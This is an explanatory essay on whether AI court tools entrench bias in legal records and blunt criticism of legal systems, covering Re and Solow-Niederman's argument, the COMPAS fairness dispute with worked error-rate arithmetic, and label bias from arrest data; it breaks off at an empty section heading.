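# Whether AI adjudication entrenches bias in legal data and shields legal systems from criticism

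## The argument and the systems it concerns

AI adjudication is the use of software trained on data to advise on, draft or make decisions in legal cases. The software may be a short formula that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. It may also be a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can read a case file and write a decision with reasons. Supporters expect faster, cheaper and more even-handed courts. Critics worry that police and court records reflect past discrimination and that software trained on them can repeat it.

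The American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman added a second worry in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). They argued that deciding cases by data could also "insulate the legal system from legitimate criticism", which would make the bias harder to attack as well as harder to remove. Either problem can occur without the other. A tool might repeat a bias that everyone can see and complain about, and a tool with very little bias might still leave the losing party with nothing to argue against.

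### Four degrees of automation

Court software takes over very different amounts of a judge's work. The simplest systems give the judge a score, usually a risk score that estimates from past cases how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss court. The judge may give the score any weight or none. Systems with a larger role recommend an outcome, such as release on conditions or a particular sentence, which the judge accepts or departs from. Others draft the order and the reasons for it, and the judge edits and signs it. In the most automated systems, the software decides the case, and no judge looks at it unless somebody appeals.

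A risk score can function as a recommendation even if the tool's manual leaves the decision to the court. This happens once the court routinely detains everyone the tool marks as high risk.

Using AI to draft judgments raises a different problem, because courts owe the losing party reasons. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a member of the Brazilian bar whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), argues that a court's power to bind people depends on a justification that a human judge wrote and can defend. On this view, statistical systems cannot supply that justification, because their outputs report correlations rather than reasons specific to the case. De Oliveira would let software support a judge's decision but never replace it. An AI-drafted judgment is hard to place under that rule, because the judge signs it but may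 only have skimmed its reasons.

Much court software, such as tools that transcribe hearings, find precedents or summarise filings, falls below all four degrees. These tools make no decisions, although a summary that omits a fact can still affect the result.

### Fitting a tool to past cases

A risk score begins as a table. Each row is a past case. Most columns hold what the court knew at the time, such as age, charge, earlier convictions and missed hearings. One column holds the thing that the designers want to predict, for instance a new arrest within two years. A program then searches for the formula that comes closest to reproducing that outcome column from the others. A common choice, logistic regression, gives each input x a weight w and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

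p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and larger sums bring it closer to one. The program compares each predicted p with the outcome recorded in the table and adjusts the weights to make the total mismatch as small as possible. If people with more earlier arrests are more likely to have a new arrest on record, the weight on earlier arrests will usually be positive. The designers then test the formula on cases they held back, convert p to a scale of, say, one to ten, and give the finished tool to the court. No step in this procedure checks whether the recorded outcomes were fair or even true.

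In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to real bail records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. From 531,921 cases, they removed duplicates, cases that never reached a bail hearing, rows with missing values and some others, leaving 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates. The outcome was whether the magistrate granted a personal bond, which lets a defendant go without paying cash bail. Instead of weights, they used decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, and fitted separate trees to each magistrate. Age, the number of previous warrants and certain types of crime mattered most across the group. Trees at most five questions deep matched between 75% and 100% of a magistrate's decisions.

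Those accuracy figures look better than they are, for two reasons. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would be right equally often. Manchanda and colleagues also first excluded the decisions that no good tree could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. When they checked a sample of these by hand, every one traced back to a mistake on a form, out-of-county charges missing from the dataset, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the dataset did not record. A tree cannot take unrecorded facts into account, even those that would have swayed a judge.

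The choice of outcome column also determines what the tool predicts. A model like the Texas ones reproduces magistrates' habits, though the researchers built those models to study the magistrates and do not propose replacing anyone. A risk score predicts defendants' later conduct as police and courts recorded it.

A language model has no outcome column of this kind. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which includes statutes and judgments, and then trains it further to follow instructions. The court supplies a case file, and the model returns prose. It has an advantage over a score because it can respond to facts for which no designer made a column. But nobody can print a short list of its inputs and weights, and a name, an address or a turn of phrase in the file may affect the result.

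In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal task that a risk score could not attempt. Other researchers had earlier set the same task for 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman suffers $750,000 of non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, in a car accident while her friend is driving. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the outcome depends on which state's law applies. The file contained a previous judge's findings, both sides' briefs and the full text of the authorities they cited. In every run, GPT-5 reached the result that the experiment defined as legally correct, while the judges reached it 52% of the time.

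### Codified and equitable justice

Re and Solow-Niederman's worry that AI adjudication could shield legal systems from criticism is part of a larger claim about what people want from courts. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment in the individual case, from codified justice, which favours standard rules over discretion. Codified justice existed before AI. A review of their article on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, mentions the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to award disability benefits. The reviewer also gives an example from football. Whether the ball crossed the line has a yes-or-no answer, which video generally settles. Whether a rough tackle deserves a penalty has always depended on the referee's sense of fairness, and the referee can use video only as a guide.

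Software favours codified justice because standard rules are cheap to automate and case-by-case judgment is expensive. Re and Solow-Niederman expect public values to shift towards the cheaper option, as people accustomed to quick and uniform decisions come to regard discretion as a defect. They call this process value updating. The law may then change to suit the software. Their example is the old requirement that a murderer act with a "malignant heart". If software can assess the measurable elements of a killing quickly and accurately, the moral element starts to look inefficient, and a legislature may redraft the crime without it.

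The experiments with language models fit this expectation rather well, though they came years later and concern a kind of system that the 2019 article did not address. In the earlier *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decided a war-crimes case and followed precedent more closely than professional judges had. Prompting did not make it decide as the judges did. Posner and Saran interpret such results cautiously. In half of the accident scenarios, the governing law was a flexible standard, which asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case, and a judge who departed from the expected answer may have been using the discretion that the standard grants. They also take seriously the possibility that judges' departures from formal rules help the law develop and help the public accept it, in which case perfect obedience to the rules would be dangerous.

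Codified justice also limits the arguments a litigant can usefully make. If a judge has discretion, a defendant can argue that the ordinary result would be unjust in their case. Under a fixed rule, the defendant has to show that the court entered a fact wrongly or challenge the rule itself, which is hard for a single defendant to do at a bail hearing.

### The argument in six premises

Re and Solow-Niederman make their case about bias and criticism in a few dense paragraphs. Laid out in order, it runs as follows.

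1. Legal data carry bias. Crime records reflect racial bias in law enforcement, and any other dataset is likewise a product of existing social structures.
2. Decisions based on such data repeat the bias and may make it worse.
3. Existing data remain the default basis for decisions until someone proves them defective, which is hard to do.
4. The scientific appearance of the software placates many of the people who might otherwise object.
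5. Promises of later improvement satisfy today's critics and so speed up adoption.
6. Courts find it hard to give up a technology once they use it, so developers lose much of their incentive to keep those promises.

If all six hold, the bias would persist and criticism of it would lose force. Society would also skip the debate about whether it wants automated adjudication at all.

Premises 1 and 2 are the familiar objection to risk scores, and they would support a complaint about bias even if everyone could see the bias. The claim that AI adjudication shields legal systems from criticism also needs the remaining premises. Premise 3 concerns who has to prove what, and with what expertise. Re and Solow-Niederman point to the early disputes over algorithmic fairness, in which critics and companies could not agree on how to measure discrimination. Courts go on using the software while the experts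 argue. Premise 4 is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Premises 5 and 6 are about markets and institutional habit, including what some legal scholars call technological-legal lock-in, the tendency of rules to become harder to change once they are built into software.

The article's claims are predictions, many of them hedged with "could" and "may", and little evidence was available in 2019. Premise 3 is also open to the objection that automated decisions can be hard to criticise without being harder to criticise than the human decisions they replace. A human judge's habits are also a default that persists until someone proves them unfair, which is difficult because nobody can put the same case to the same judge twice with only the defendant's race changed.

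Re and Solow-Niederman anticipate this objection. They concede that human discretion already has problems of bias, and that automation could make them "both more visible and more easily corrected". Others have since made the point more enthusiastically. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), for example, holds that a few central systems would allow evaluation and correction that human staffs do not.

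They answer that the prospect of correction is what makes promises of reform persuasive, which brings back premises 5 and 6. They add that even if software is on balance easier to perfect than human judgment, critics will face a new obstacle, because they must understand a data-based system and then explain its faults to everyone else.

Given that answer, the conclusion about criticism can hold even if the tools turn out to be less biased than the judges. Someone who cares only about outcomes may not be troubled by this, since a bias that engineers quietly remove needs no public complaint. Re and Solow-Niederman could reply with a point they make elsewhere in the article, that some theories of procedural justice treat public engagement with the law as good in itself. Readers who reject those theories will want evidence that tools nobody can effectively criticise also go uncorrected.

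They think the most promising remedy is for government to do more to shape the market for court software. It could set requirements for winning contracts or build its own public tool. This addresses premise 6, because a developer that must keep meeting a standard has a reason to keep improving its software after the sale. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) makes a similar but narrower proposal for a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges can test advanced models.

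### What courts use in late 2026

The best figures on judges' own use of AI come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges, drawn at random from a study population of 1,738. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%.

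The uses that matter most here were rare. Among the 110 judges who answered the question about purposes, five (4.5%) used AI to inform decisions, two (1.8%) to draft documents filed in cases and two (1.8%) to make decisions. These numbers are too small to generalize confidently to the whole judiciary. Fewer than a quarter of the sample replied, and some answers were inconsistent. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, though a few questions earlier they had reported using one of the listed tools. Some did not know what their clerks were doing. The questionnaire listed chatbots and legal research products but not risk scores, so a judge who reads a risk score at every bail hearing could truthfully have answered "never" throughout.

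AI drafting does happen on a small scale. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes one US judge, Goddard, who uses AI for tasks including first drafts of orders and has written guidelines for her chambers staff.

Elsewhere, governments mostly describe AI tools that assist judges. The UK's Ministry of Justice plans to trial AI that analyses case material, conducts legal research and identifies Crown Court cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants*. India's government told parliament in July 2026 that a legal research tool for judges was in pilot testing and that it had developed another to help judges dictate orders and judgments, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). The evidence for China is thinner. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, De Oliveira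 uses Shanghai's "206 System" as a main example and writes that systems in various jurisdictions already generate sentencing recommendations and draft judgments, but gives no figures on how often judges rely on them.

Abu Dhabi has announced the most ambitious plan. Its justice authorities intend to introduce an AI court platform under human control, according to a state news agency report cited in *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026). The platform is to prepare decisions under human supervision from the following year, according to *Феміда на алгоритмах* (Тітаренко). That would make it a large-scale drafting system. None of these courts has announced plans to decide cases without a human involved.

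Premises 1 and 2, as Re and Solow-Niederman stated them, apply most directly to risk scores, where a recorded outcome feeds straight into a number that a judge sees. For the research and drafting assistants now spreading through the courts, the route from biased records to biased decisions is longer and less certain. The premises about criticism and adoption apply to both kinds of tool, and California presents a more basic difficulty than any the 2019 article described. Judges there are testing an AI assistant, and *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that people with a case before the court will not know whether the assistant is reviewing it.

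## What counts as bias in a legal decision tool

The first two premises of the argument are that legal data are biased and that decisions based on the data repeat that bias. Whether these premises are true of a particular tool depends on what "bias" means, and people who argue about court software use the word for at least five different things. A tool can have one kind of bias without the others, and removing one sometimes creates another.

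### Five meanings of the word

The simplest kind of bias to define is a disparity, a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Suppose a risk score marks 40% of men and 15% of women as high risk. Few people would call that bias against men, because men reoffend more often. The philosopher Robert Long notes in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that the difference in reoffending rates between men and women is far greater than any difference between racial groups. A court that insisted on marking equal shares of men and women as high risk would have to detain women who pose little risk or release men who pose a lot. A disparity is therefore a reason to look for a cause, which may not be unfair.

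Other people object to the use of group membership itself, for instance a formula with race as one of its inputs. Leaving race out does not guarantee equal treatment, because a permitted input such as a postcode can act as a proxy for it. Designers who want to remove racial bias may also need to know each defendant's race. Suppose unemployment is a strong sign of future arrest among white defendants and a weak one among Black defendants. A formula without race has to give unemployment one intermediate weight for everyone, which overstates the risk of unemployed Black defendants. Adding race would correct the error, but if using race is itself bias, the corrected formula is the biased one. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, describes scholars who accept that conclusion and defend such corrections as affirmative action. According to the article, these scholars are assuming that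 the corrections discriminate against white people.

A tool can also make different mistakes about different groups. Its false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom it marks as high risk, and its false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it marks as low risk. A higher false positive rate is clearly open to complaint if it sends innocent members of one group to jail more often. But suppose the court uses the same scores to allocate places on a helpful support programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses a similar case to show that the higher rate then no longer looks unfair to that group. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the unfairness cannot lie in them alone.

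A tool is miscalibrated when people with the same score have different rates of the recorded outcome depending on their group. COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts, was miscalibrated by sex in Broward County, Florida. Of the people it rated high risk there, 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A judge who treats the high-risk label the same way for everyone will therefore detain women on weaker evidence than men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. Using it would fix the calibration by treating people differently according to their sex.

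The fifth meaning is the most awkward, because the tool makes no mistake. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper, describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears once the analyst controls for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left members of the minority worse off on all of these, and they are in fact less likely to repay. A court can face the same situation. If housing discrimination has pushed a family to the edge of a city, where few buses run, its members may in fact be more likely to miss a hearing.

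Some philosophers hold that acting on such a prediction compounds the original injustice. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman treats this as a moral reason against doing so, but one that other reasons can outweigh. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* takes a stricter view of what counts as bias. It argues that calling an algorithm biased amounts to demanding that somebody fix it, and that the usual definitions base this demand on egalitarian ideas of justice that people can reasonably reject. Under either view, better data will not help here, because the data are already accurate. Re and Solow-Niederman's first premise also covers this kind of case, because they count every dataset as a product of existing social structures.

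### The COMPAS dispute

Two of these meanings, unequal error rates and miscalibration, came into conflict publicly in 2016. ProPublica, an American news organisation, used Florida's open-records law to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. This is a flawed measure of crime, but it was close to the one COMPAS's developer used.

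Northpointe labelled COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high together as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attracted more interest from supervision agencies than low scores. It compared Black and white defendants and found the following.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
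| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffending among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case for bias on the tool's two error rates, which differed by race even though race was not an input. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk.

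Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, replied by pointing to the last row of the table. A higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both races, and slightly more often for Black defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company wrote that ProPublica's statistics ignored the two groups' different reoffending rates and had produced "a false conclusion of racial bias". Outside researchers also found that each score from 1 to 10 meant the same for both races.

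Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "higher risk" was too low. ProPublica had already tried a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 and above, and the gap grew. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be rated higher risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a more serious problem. A mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the figures for how often a rating was right, which Northpointe's defence depended on. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

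### Why both sets of figures could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that the two sides were describing two consequences of the same arithmetic. For any group and any tool that sorts people into high and low risk,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate. FPR is the false positive rate.

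The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the tool wrongly flags TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

A hypothetical tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, one with a reoffending rate of 50% and the other with a rate of 20%. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

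| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The formula gives the same answers: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A, and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Nobody designed the tool to produce this gap, and nothing can remove it while the other three quantities in the formula stay the same.

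Equalising the false positive rates would require making the tool worse in another way. If group A's rate were cut to 10% and 60% of its flags were still correct, the tool could flag only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 40% while still catching 60% of its reoffenders would require flagging another 240 people who will not reoffend. That would equalise both error rates, but it would help nobody in group A, and only 27% of the flags in group B would be correct.

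Better prediction shrinks all these numbers, but the conflict disappears only if prediction is perfect or the two groups reoffend equally often. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores on a scale in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Except in those two cases, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for people who reoffend and also for people who don't.

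Applied to the Broward County figures, the identity also shows how much of the gap in false positive rates Northpointe's explanation accounts for. The difference in reoffending rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate, but the actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which would have raised the ratio to about 2.2. Its flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants, which brought the ratio down to 1.9. One would expect a single cutoff to produce the gap in the share of reoffenders flagged. When *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) modelled a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, the first group had more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared cutoff.

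Chouldechova calculated that if flags had to be right equally often for both races, matching the Black false positive rate to the white one would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed 28%. At least in some cases, Chouldechova prefers a compromise that lets flags be right somewhat more often for one group than for the other, for example by giving each group its own cutoff. This reduces the gap in error rates but holds defendants to different standards according to race.

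*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes keeping more of both properties by requiring that the underlying scores be calibrated and that the yes-or-no flags derived from them have equal error rates across groups. The theorem still holds, because the flags will be right more often for one group than for the other, but a judge who reads the score sees a number that means the same thing for everyone.

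### Whether unequal errors are unfair

The arithmetic shows that a choice between measures is necessary, but not which measures, if any, are relevant to fairness, and philosophers disagree sharply about this. Brian Hedden argues that of the many statistical measures proposed, only a form of calibration is necessary for fairness. On this view, the measure ProPublica relied on may not indicate unfairness at all.

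Hedden replaces races with two rooms of people. Everyone holds a coin labeled with its true chance of heads, and an algorithm predicts each toss by reading the label. It is hard to see how the algorithm could treat anyone more fairly. Each room has 100 people. In room A, 80 hold coins with a 75% chance of heads and 20 hold coins with a 25% chance, and in room B the numbers are reversed. If the algorithm predicts heads only for the 75% coins, it will be wrong about roughly 57% of the people in room A whose coins land tails and about 8% of those in room B, entirely because the rooms have different mixes of coins.

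This is a strong argument against treating unequal false positive rates as unfair in themselves. It is a weaker defence of real risk scores, because the coins in the story are perfectly labelled and nobody got a bad one through an injustice. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that history matters. On their account, a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable cost to everyone else. David Grant describes a related problem, "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts reoffending, so a poor defendant who would never reoffend has few ways to prove it.

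A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore everything about defendants except their group. In the worked example, it could do this by giving everybody in group A a 50% risk and everybody in group B a 20% risk. Lily Hu adds that a score calibrated for Black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other division of the same people, unless its predictions are perfect. It is therefore too strong to claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who receives it.

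Hellman takes a middle position that seems to fit the COMPAS figures best. Jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are both serious mistakes, and a fair system weighs them the same way for everybody. If the ratio of one mistake to the other differs between groups, the system may not be doing so. In the worked example the ratio is one to one in both groups, so this test raises no suspicion. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 151 Black defendants for every 100 Black reoffenders it missed, and about 76 white defendants for every 100 white reoffenders it missed. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) reports the same imbalance in another form, with Black defendants reoffending less often than their share of high-risk ratings implied and white defendants more often. Base rates also affect these ratios, so Hellman treats a difference only as grounds for suspicion.

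The best measure may also depend on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is a person held who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, it suggests that equal false negative rates may matter more. This advice is sensible but limited, because a single COMPAS score can reach officials who decide about bail, sentencing and parole. Little in the policy literature would help them choose a measure. As Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI*, official frameworks for AI mostly condemn every kind of unfairness without saying which kind of fairness to sacrifice when they conflict.

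### What the state owes each defendant

All of these measures compare one group with another. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks this comparison has drawn attention away from a more basic question. He asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people because of what they might do is contentious whatever their race, and so is relying on a score they can neither understand nor challenge. An audit that compares error rates between groups would not address either objection.

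Among defendants rated higher risk by COMPAS's separate score for violent crime, 21% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. That is close to equal treatment by Northpointe's preferred standard, but the rating was wrong about roughly four in five people in each group.

Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. If they are right, the dispute over how to distribute false positives wrongly assumes that courts should detain people based on these scores.

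Narayanan also gives reasons why group comparisons became the dominant approach. They give computer scientists a well-defined mathematical problem, lawyers can apply existing discrimination law to them, and the public understands them easily. Companies found them less threatening than calls for wholesale reform. Reformers have been more successful at getting statistical disparities fixed than at securing explanations and appeals, which cost money because people have to handle them.

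That history is plausible, but it doesn't show that one concern displaced the other. Narayanan admits that the claim that small improvements forestall deeper reform is hard to test, and doesn't want to abandon error rates, which can be a sign that something is wrong with the larger system. A defendant might reasonably want to be able to complain both that the court treats people like them worse than others and that it should not treat anybody this way.

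### Whether the dispute blunted criticism

The COMPAS dispute gives some support to the third premise of the argument in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, that biased data stay in use until someone proves them defective. Because measures of bias conflict, a company accused of bias can usually find one that its product passes and truthfully cite it in reply. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the arguments in the dispute, writes that each side's "discursive strategies" included choosing which error to count. A reader without statistical training could easily conclude that the matter was too technical to have an opinion on.

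If the software's scientific look was supposed to placate the public, however, it does not seem to have worked in this case. Narayanan recalls that the academic debate "mattered little in terms of public perception", because the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves". By this account, the idea that algorithms can be biased went from the fringe to near consensus within a few years.

The dispute made criticism among specialists more precise. Before 2016, a critic could call a risk score biased and a vendor could deny it without either having to say what they meant by bias. Since Chouldechova's proof, both have to state which mistake they care about and who should bear it. Those are questions about values, which a legislature or a court can answer without knowing any statistics. A comparable exchange about a human judge is hard to imagine, because nobody records a judge's false positive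 rate. ProPublica could audit the risk score without Northpointe's secret formula because it needed only the scores and outcomes.

The gain went mostly to people with data and time. ProPublica needed thousands of other people's records and a state with strong open-records laws, and no defendant can assemble such evidence for a bail hearing. Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin's courts concerned only his own sentence. Both sides of the dispute over the audit also treated a new arrest as proof of reoffending and the absence of one as proof of good behaviour, so no choice of measure could show whether the arrest records themselves were fair.

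## How legal records carry past bias into a model

The effect of biased records on a tool depends on what its designers set it to predict. The two main choices are what judges decided and what happened to defendants afterwards, and the records of each have different flaws.

### Predicting defendants or imitating judges

Most risk scores predict an outcome such as a new arrest. Someone who commits a crime is counted only if the police arrest them, so any bias in where officers patrol and whom they stop affects the score. Other tools imitate decisions, such as past sentences or the bail rulings in the Texas study, and their bias comes from the judges who made those decisions. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, summarises research in which implicit biases affected how judges set bail, assessed witnesses and chose sentences.

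Software that learns from written judgments largely imitates the judges who wrote them. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024) that many legal datasets consist of text by judges, so programs trained on them are in effect models of judges.

A remedy for bias in a tool that predicts arrests may not help a tool that recommends sentences. If police arrest members of one group too readily, designers can try to predict only arrests for violence, or estimate how much crime the police missed. Neither step helps a sentencing tool, because its data already show what sentences judges imposed. A judge did impose the twelve months on record, but that sentence may have been unfair. Designers of a sentencing tool can look for groups whose members received longer sentences than others with the same charge and criminal record, and subtract the difference.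 They can do this because the court recorded every sentence, whereas nobody recorded the crimes that led to no arrest.

A model that imitates judges could also average their decisions. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao has proposed a tool that predicts what a typical judge would regard as a proportionate sentence, and *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021) adapts it for New Zealand. Averaging would cancel out one judge's unusual harshness but preserve any bias that most judges share. Training the model to predict defendants' later arrests instead would remove that shared bias but introduce the bias of the police. Some police bias reaches sentencing tools anyway, because they usually take the offender's criminal record as an input.

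### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Label bias is error that arises when the recorded outcome differs from what it is meant to measure by different amounts for different groups. Risk scores, for example, usually use arrest as a measure of offending.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 300 people in each group reoffend. Each reoffender commits one offence, and the police never arrest an innocent person. They make an arrest for 60% of the offences in group A and 30% of those in group B.

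| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of offences followed by arrest | 60% | 30% |
| People recorded as reoffending | 180 | 90 |
| Reoffenders with no arrest on record | 120 | 210 |
| Average score, if calibrated to arrests | 18% | 9% |
| True rate of reoffending | 30% | 30% |

The model rates group A as twice as risky as group B, although the two are equally risky. If everyone received their group's average score and the court detained people scoring above 15%, it would detain all of group A and none of group B. Collecting ten times as many records would only make the model's estimate of the two-to-one ratio more precise.

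An audit that uses the same records finds no fault with the model. Of the people who score 18%, 18% are arrested again, and of those who score 9%, 9% are, so the model passes the test that Northpointe relied on. ProPublica's test is also unreliable, because it counts a flag as false if the person has no new arrest. Of the 910 people in group B with no new arrest, 210 did reoffend, as did 120 of the 820 in group A. The test counts all of them as not having reoffended, and it makes this mistake more often in group B.

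Something close to this example has happened with drug crime in the United States. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) cites figures showing that Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, while police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Federal investigations in Baltimore, Ferguson and New Orleans also found racial disparities in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain. A tool that predicts arrest for any offence includes all these arrests in its outcome column.

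The COMPAS data offer suggestive evidence that biased arrests affect recorded reoffending rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compared otherwise similar Black and white people in the data and found a gap of 12.42% to 19.01% in their recorded reoffending rates, depending on the method. This is similar to earlier estimates of racial bias in arrests, which the study takes as a strong indication, though not proof, that biased arrests are the cause. The gap could also reflect differences between these people that the data omit.

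Violent crime does not follow the same pattern. Some researchers regard arrests for violence as nearly free of racial bias because officers have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and small for murder and rape.

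If the example above used those overall rates, 300 white reoffenders would have 168 arrests on record and 300 Black reoffenders would have 126. The label bias would then make Black defendants look safer than they are. The lower arrest rate could still reflect problems for Black communities. Among the possible explanations Fogliato and colleagues consider are that police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, and that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may trust the police less and be less willing to help them find a suspect.

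Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. A score built only on Memphis records might therefore have little racial label bias for assault, while one built on records from all of Tennessee could have a lot. These figures also cover only crimes that the police knew about, so they don't show whether Black or white victims are less likely to report a crime.

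Restricting a tool to violent crime creates another problem, because police made arrests in only about a quarter of the recorded rapes, compared with around 70% of the murders. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a score fitted to arrests could severely understate the risk that sex offenders pose, whatever their race.

### Auditing without trusting the arrests

An auditor who suspects label bias can try to work back from arrests to offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) does this for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. When the study matched people by their past arrests, the racial bias in risk scores looked fairly modest. But two people with equal numbers of arrests may have committed very different numbers of crimes. The study therefore used national surveys to estimate the share of offences that led to arrest in each group defined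 by age, sex and race, and divided:

offences = arrests / arrest rate

In the worked example, this gives 180 / 0.6 = 300 for one group and 90 / 0.3 = 300 for the other, so the false difference disappears. The estimates are only as accurate as the arrest rates, and rates from a national survey may be inaccurate for a single Texas county. The method also estimates only group totals, so it cannot identify which people without an arrest offended.

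The method in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) requires less information. It represents the amount of label bias by a parameter, α, and an auditor can use it without knowing α's true value. The paper applies the method to re-examine the fairness of COMPAS and a Pennsylvania tool. If a tool looks fair only when α is zero, its defenders have to argue that the arrests are unbiased.

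### Outcomes that nobody could observe

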